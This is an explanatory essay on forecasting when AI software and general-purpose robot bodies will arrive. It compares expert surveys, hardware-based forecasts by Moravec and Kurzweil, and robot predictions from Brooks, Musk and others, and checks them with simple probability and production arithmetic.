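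The Forecasting Research Institute's result is the best evidence that robot bodies don't account for most of these differences. The institute's definition leaves out physical work, yet its experts' median date is three years later than the researchers' date for machines that can do *every* task, and about 18 years later than the Metaculus date for an AI that can build a model car. Other requirements in the institute's definition push the date back. The AI has to beat the 90th percentile of professionals in every non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. More than half of the panel must also agree that such an AI exists.

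Even 2050 isn't quite comparable with the other medians, because it is conditional on the event happening before 2100. The median expert gives that an 80% chance. The overall chance by 2050 is therefore about 80% × 50%, or 40%. The experts' conditional forecast reaches 75% in 2065, so the overall chance would pass 50% in roughly 2057. (This treats the median answers as if one person had given them all.)

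The forecasters may also have underestimated software. The experts' median forecast was that by the end of 2026, AI would be able to complete 3.4-hour tasks 80% of the time. METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes on 8 May, before the survey had closed. The researchers' survey is from 2023, and its date for high-level machine intelligence was 13 years earlier than in the 2022 survey, so it is a poor guide to what the same people would predict now.

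### Combining two uncertain dates

Suppose a forecaster gives suitable software a 50% chance of existing by 2040, and suitable bodies a 50% chance as well. The chance that both will exist is

P(software and bodies) = P(software) × P(bodies, given software).

If human-level software and suitable robot bodies each have a 50% chance of arriving by 2040, the chance of having both depends on how the two are related. If they are independent, it is 50% × 50% = 25%. If they always arrive together, it is 50% × 100% = 50%. If the arrival of the software would raise the chance of suitable bodies to 80%, it is 50% × 80% = 40%. So a person who expects human-level software by 2040 and a person who thinks a full replacement for manual workers is unlikely by then may agree on all of these probabilities.

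Progress in software and progress in robot bodies are probably linked. Capable software would make robots far more valuable, which would give companies a reason to build gear factories and design better hands. Sturdy robots also help improve software, because they can survive more failed attempts and collect more training data. Faster chips help with both, and a major war or financial crash could delay both.

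But even if suitable software always led to suitable robot bodies, the bodies could arrive years later. If they always came five years after the software, the chance of having both by 2040 would equal the chance of having the software by 2035. A forecaster who gives the software a 35% chance of arriving by 2035 would then see a 35% chance of having both by 2040.

The same reasoning shows how far a physical requirement should move a median date. If software and bodies are independent and equally likely to be ready by any given year, the chance that both are ready reaches 50% when the chance for each reaches about 71%, since 0.71 × 0.71 is about 0.5. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave a 50% chance by 2050 and 75% by 2065, which puts the 71% point at about 2062. Requiring bodies with the same spread of dates would therefore delay the median by about 12 years if the two were independent,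 and by less if they were linked. A forecaster who expects a delay of 69 years would have to think that bodies are generations behind software, which few people who work on robots seem to believe.

### Dating AI by its hardware

An older method of forecasting AI skips the software. The forecaster estimates the brain's computing power and works out when a computer of that power will be affordable. In AI Impacts' version, the number of years to wait is

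*T* = log(*H* / *C*) / log(*R*),

where *H* is the computing per dollar that would match a brain at a person's cost, *C* is what a dollar buys now, and *R* is the factor by which that grows each year. If a dollar has to buy 100 times as much computing as it does now, and the amount doubles every year, the wait is log(100) / log(2), or 6.6 years.

AI Impacts' own ranges for 2017 ran from 14 years earlier to 41 years later, or 2003 to 2058. Both figures assume slow growth of 16% a year. At 78%, the fastest rate AI Impacts considered, the longest wait falls to about 11 years.

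Moravec used this method in 1998. He expected computers that matched his figure for the brain, roughly 3 × 10^13 FLOP/s, to be cheap in the 2020s. At the RTX 5090's price and speed, $1,000 now buys at least 4 × 10^13 FLOP/s. A graphics card is less flexible than the general-purpose computers he had in mind, but he got the decade right while extrapolating over a roughly millionfold increase in computing power.

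The inventor Ray Kurzweil was less accurate about the hardware. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), he estimated the brain's computing at 2 × 10^16 calculations a second by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations a second per connection. He expected $1,000 to buy that much computing by about 2020. In 2026, $1,000 buys around 500 times less, though counting cruder 4-bit arithmetic would narrow the gap. Much of the error comes from the figure of 200 calculations a second, since Carlsmith puts neurons' average firing rate at no more than about one spike a second.

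Kurzweil did allow time for the software. He predicted that a machine would pass the Turing test by 2029, about nine years after the hardware became cheap. That date hasn't arrived, but given what language models can do now, his prediction looks much more plausible than it did to most of his critics at the time.

With this method, even a very large error in estimating the brain's computing power causes only a moderate error in the forecast date. If the price of computing halves every two years, a 500-fold error moves the date by about 18 years. A roughly correct date is therefore weak evidence that the forecaster understood the brain.

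The method's main weakness is that it doesn't account for how the software will be developed. In 2008 the supercomputer Roadrunner passed 10^15 FLOP/s, the amount Carlsmith thinks is probably enough to match a brain, but nobody had a program for it that came close to human-level intelligence. AI Impacts argued that if hardware mattered much more than software, human-level AI should have existed already or been due within a few decades of 2017, and that its absence so far was some evidence against that view. The method also leaves out the computing needed for training.

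But Moravec and Kurzweil were right that scale mattered. Machines learned to converse, program and prove theorems only once developers could train them with vastly more computing than the computers of the 1970s could supply, though McCarthy thought those computers were fast enough. Most of the largest gains in algorithms came from designs that help only at that scale. The hardware method gave people in the 1990s a rough idea of when to start watching AI closely, which most AI forecasts did not.

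Forecasting from computing power did much worse with robots. In *Robot* (1999), Moravec expected the first general-purpose robots by about 2010, with minds comparable to a lizard's and able to do simple chores, and robots with human-level minds by 2040. By 2010, cheap computers had the power he thought a lizard-like mind needed, but the most successful household robot was still a vacuum cleaner. Instructions per second don't measure progress in robot hands or in the software that controls them.

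Some newer forecasts still focus on computing but no longer rely on estimates of the brain. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), from the AI Futures Project, describes a model that uses METR's time horizons to estimate how much "effective compute" (computing adjusted for better algorithms) an "Automated Coder" would need. An Automated Coder is an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human programmers than do without it. The model includes software progress, which answers much of the old objection. But an Automated Coder has no body, so we can't infer from its arrival date when robots will be able to do physical work.

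### Forecasts for robots

Forecasts about robots themselves are rarer, and many come from people who sell them. The table gives some of the more specific ones.

| Forecast | Made by | How it stands in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sales of industrial robots will grow slowly | Deloitte, 2020 | Correct, by its count of roughly 500,000 a year since 2021 |
| A laboratory robot that can get around almost any US home, no earlier than 2026; an affordable one, no earlier than 2035 | Brooks, 2018 | No laboratory demonstration by mid-2026, according to Brooks |
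| Robots that physically help elderly people with several tasks, no earlier than 2028 | Brooks, 2018 | Brooks already counts it as correct |
| Robots that carry parcels from a van into a house, in use no earlier than 2028 | Brooks, 2018 | Brooks already counts it as correct |
| Dexterous robot hands generally available between 2030 and 2040 | Brooks, 2018 | Open |
| Dexterity in regular use still far below a human hand's after 2036 | Brooks, 2025 | Open |
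| Commercial robots that can build a personal computer unaided, August 2030 | 19 forecasters on Metaculus, 2026 | Open |
| Humanoids in 10% of US homes by 2030 | The head of a humanoid company, according to Brooks | Open, but far off course |
| At least a billion humanoids by 2040 | Musk, other executives and investors, according to *MetaTrend Robotics* (2024) | Open |

Brooks has published a scorecard of his predictions every year since 2018. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) concludes that they have held up well and that, if anything, he was slightly too optimistic. The record is impressive compared with what robot companies were promising. But most of his robot predictions say only that something won't happen before a certain year, so they are correct whether the robot arrives in that year, 50 years later or never. His prediction about care for the elderly will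 count as correct in 2028, although he now thinks the real date is "much, much further away". His prediction about robot hands is a better test because he also gave a latest date, adding "I hope!"

His view of humanoids in January 2026 was also somewhat too harsh. He wrote that the companies' robots had not demonstrated any practical work, but by then Figure's robots had loaded over 90,000 parts at BMW. His broader view has support, though. In February 2026, Epoch AI found that robots that mainly need to move around were in commercial use, delivering food and inspecting remote infrastructure, while most tasks that involve handling objects were still in the laboratory.

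Robot developers have been much more hopeful. In October 2025, according to Deccan Herald, Musk said that Tesla's Optimus could probably achieve five times a person's yearly productivity because it can work day and night. He also expects it to be an excellent surgeon. A year has 8,760 hours and a full-time worker works about 2,000, so even a robot that never stopped for charging or repairs would have to work slightly faster than a person to achieve this. Even when people control them remotely, robots currently take several times longer than people using their own hands.

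Tesla's earlier targets for Optimus have slipped. Tesla announced the robot in August 2021, according to Metaculus' *Will Tesla mass produce humanoid robots*. In January 2025 Musk told investors that Tesla planned to build about 10,000 that year and would probably manage several thousand. Manufacturers worldwide made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025, and Tesla announced that production on its converted car lines had begun only in October 2026.

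Simple arithmetic is a useful check on the larger claims. The United States has about 130 million households, so putting a humanoid in a tenth of them would take 13 million robots. If factories make 50,000 in 2026 and double their output every year, the world will have made only about 1.6 million by the end of 2030. Quadrupling output every year would produce about 17 million, and most of those would have to go to American homes.

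Fast growth over 14 years could produce a billion humanoids by 2040. If output doubled every year and each robot lasted five years, about 1.6 billion would be in use in 2040. But that rate would be hard to sustain for so long. Brooks says launches of SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket grew 38% a year for eight years, a very high sustained rate for a complex technology. At 38%, the world would have about 13 million humanoids in 2040. Humanoid output could grow faster than that, because rockets are a poor model for mass-produced machines and output of four-legged robots has recently more than doubled each year. The two rates give answers more than a hundredfold apart, and nobody knows which is closer to the truth.

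In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, Brooks argues that people make bad forecasts because they confuse the speed of research with the speed of adoption. He estimates that a new idea takes 10 to 20 years to become a reliable laboratory demonstration. Mass adoption then typically takes 20 years or more even for software, and longer for hardware. In 1987 he first heard a talk about a self-driving car on a motorway, and in 2026 Waymo's driverless taxis are still few compared with the number of cars in San Francisco. Chatbots are an exception, since hundreds of millions of people were using them within a few years, but they ran on phones and computers that people already owned, and there is no comparable stock of humanoid robots.

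Some people in the industry have lowered their expectations too. Brooks quotes a Wall Street Journal report from December 2025 in which several founders of humanoid companies called the machines overhyped. Pras Velagapudi, the chief technology officer of Agility Robotics, takes a position between Brooks and Musk, and told Deccan Herald that general-purpose robots don't need human-level dexterity to be valuable. If he is right, sales could grow quickly for years without bringing full automation of labour close, and a sales forecast would be weak evidence of when a human-level body will arrive.

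Forecasters who consider jobs face the same problem of how many robots are needed. On Metaculus' *Laborers and Movers*, which collects predictions of employment in manual work up to 2035, one forecaster said, "If you want to make 7M jobs disappear, you need a lot of robots." Another expects near-term effects because companies are aiming their humanoid robots at these jobs.

In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra and the journalist Timothy Lee discuss whether today's humanoids have "bad bodies" or "bad brains". Cotra leans towards bad brains. Lee estimates that once there is a working prototype with all the characteristics we'd expect of a human, it would take another 10 to 20 years to reach 100 million or a billion robots that are cost-effective and easy to repair. Because his estimate starts from the prototype, it is compatible with very different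 forecasts of when the software will be ready. If the prototype appeared in 2032, when Metaculus users expect the first general AI, robots would reach those numbers between 2042 and 2052.
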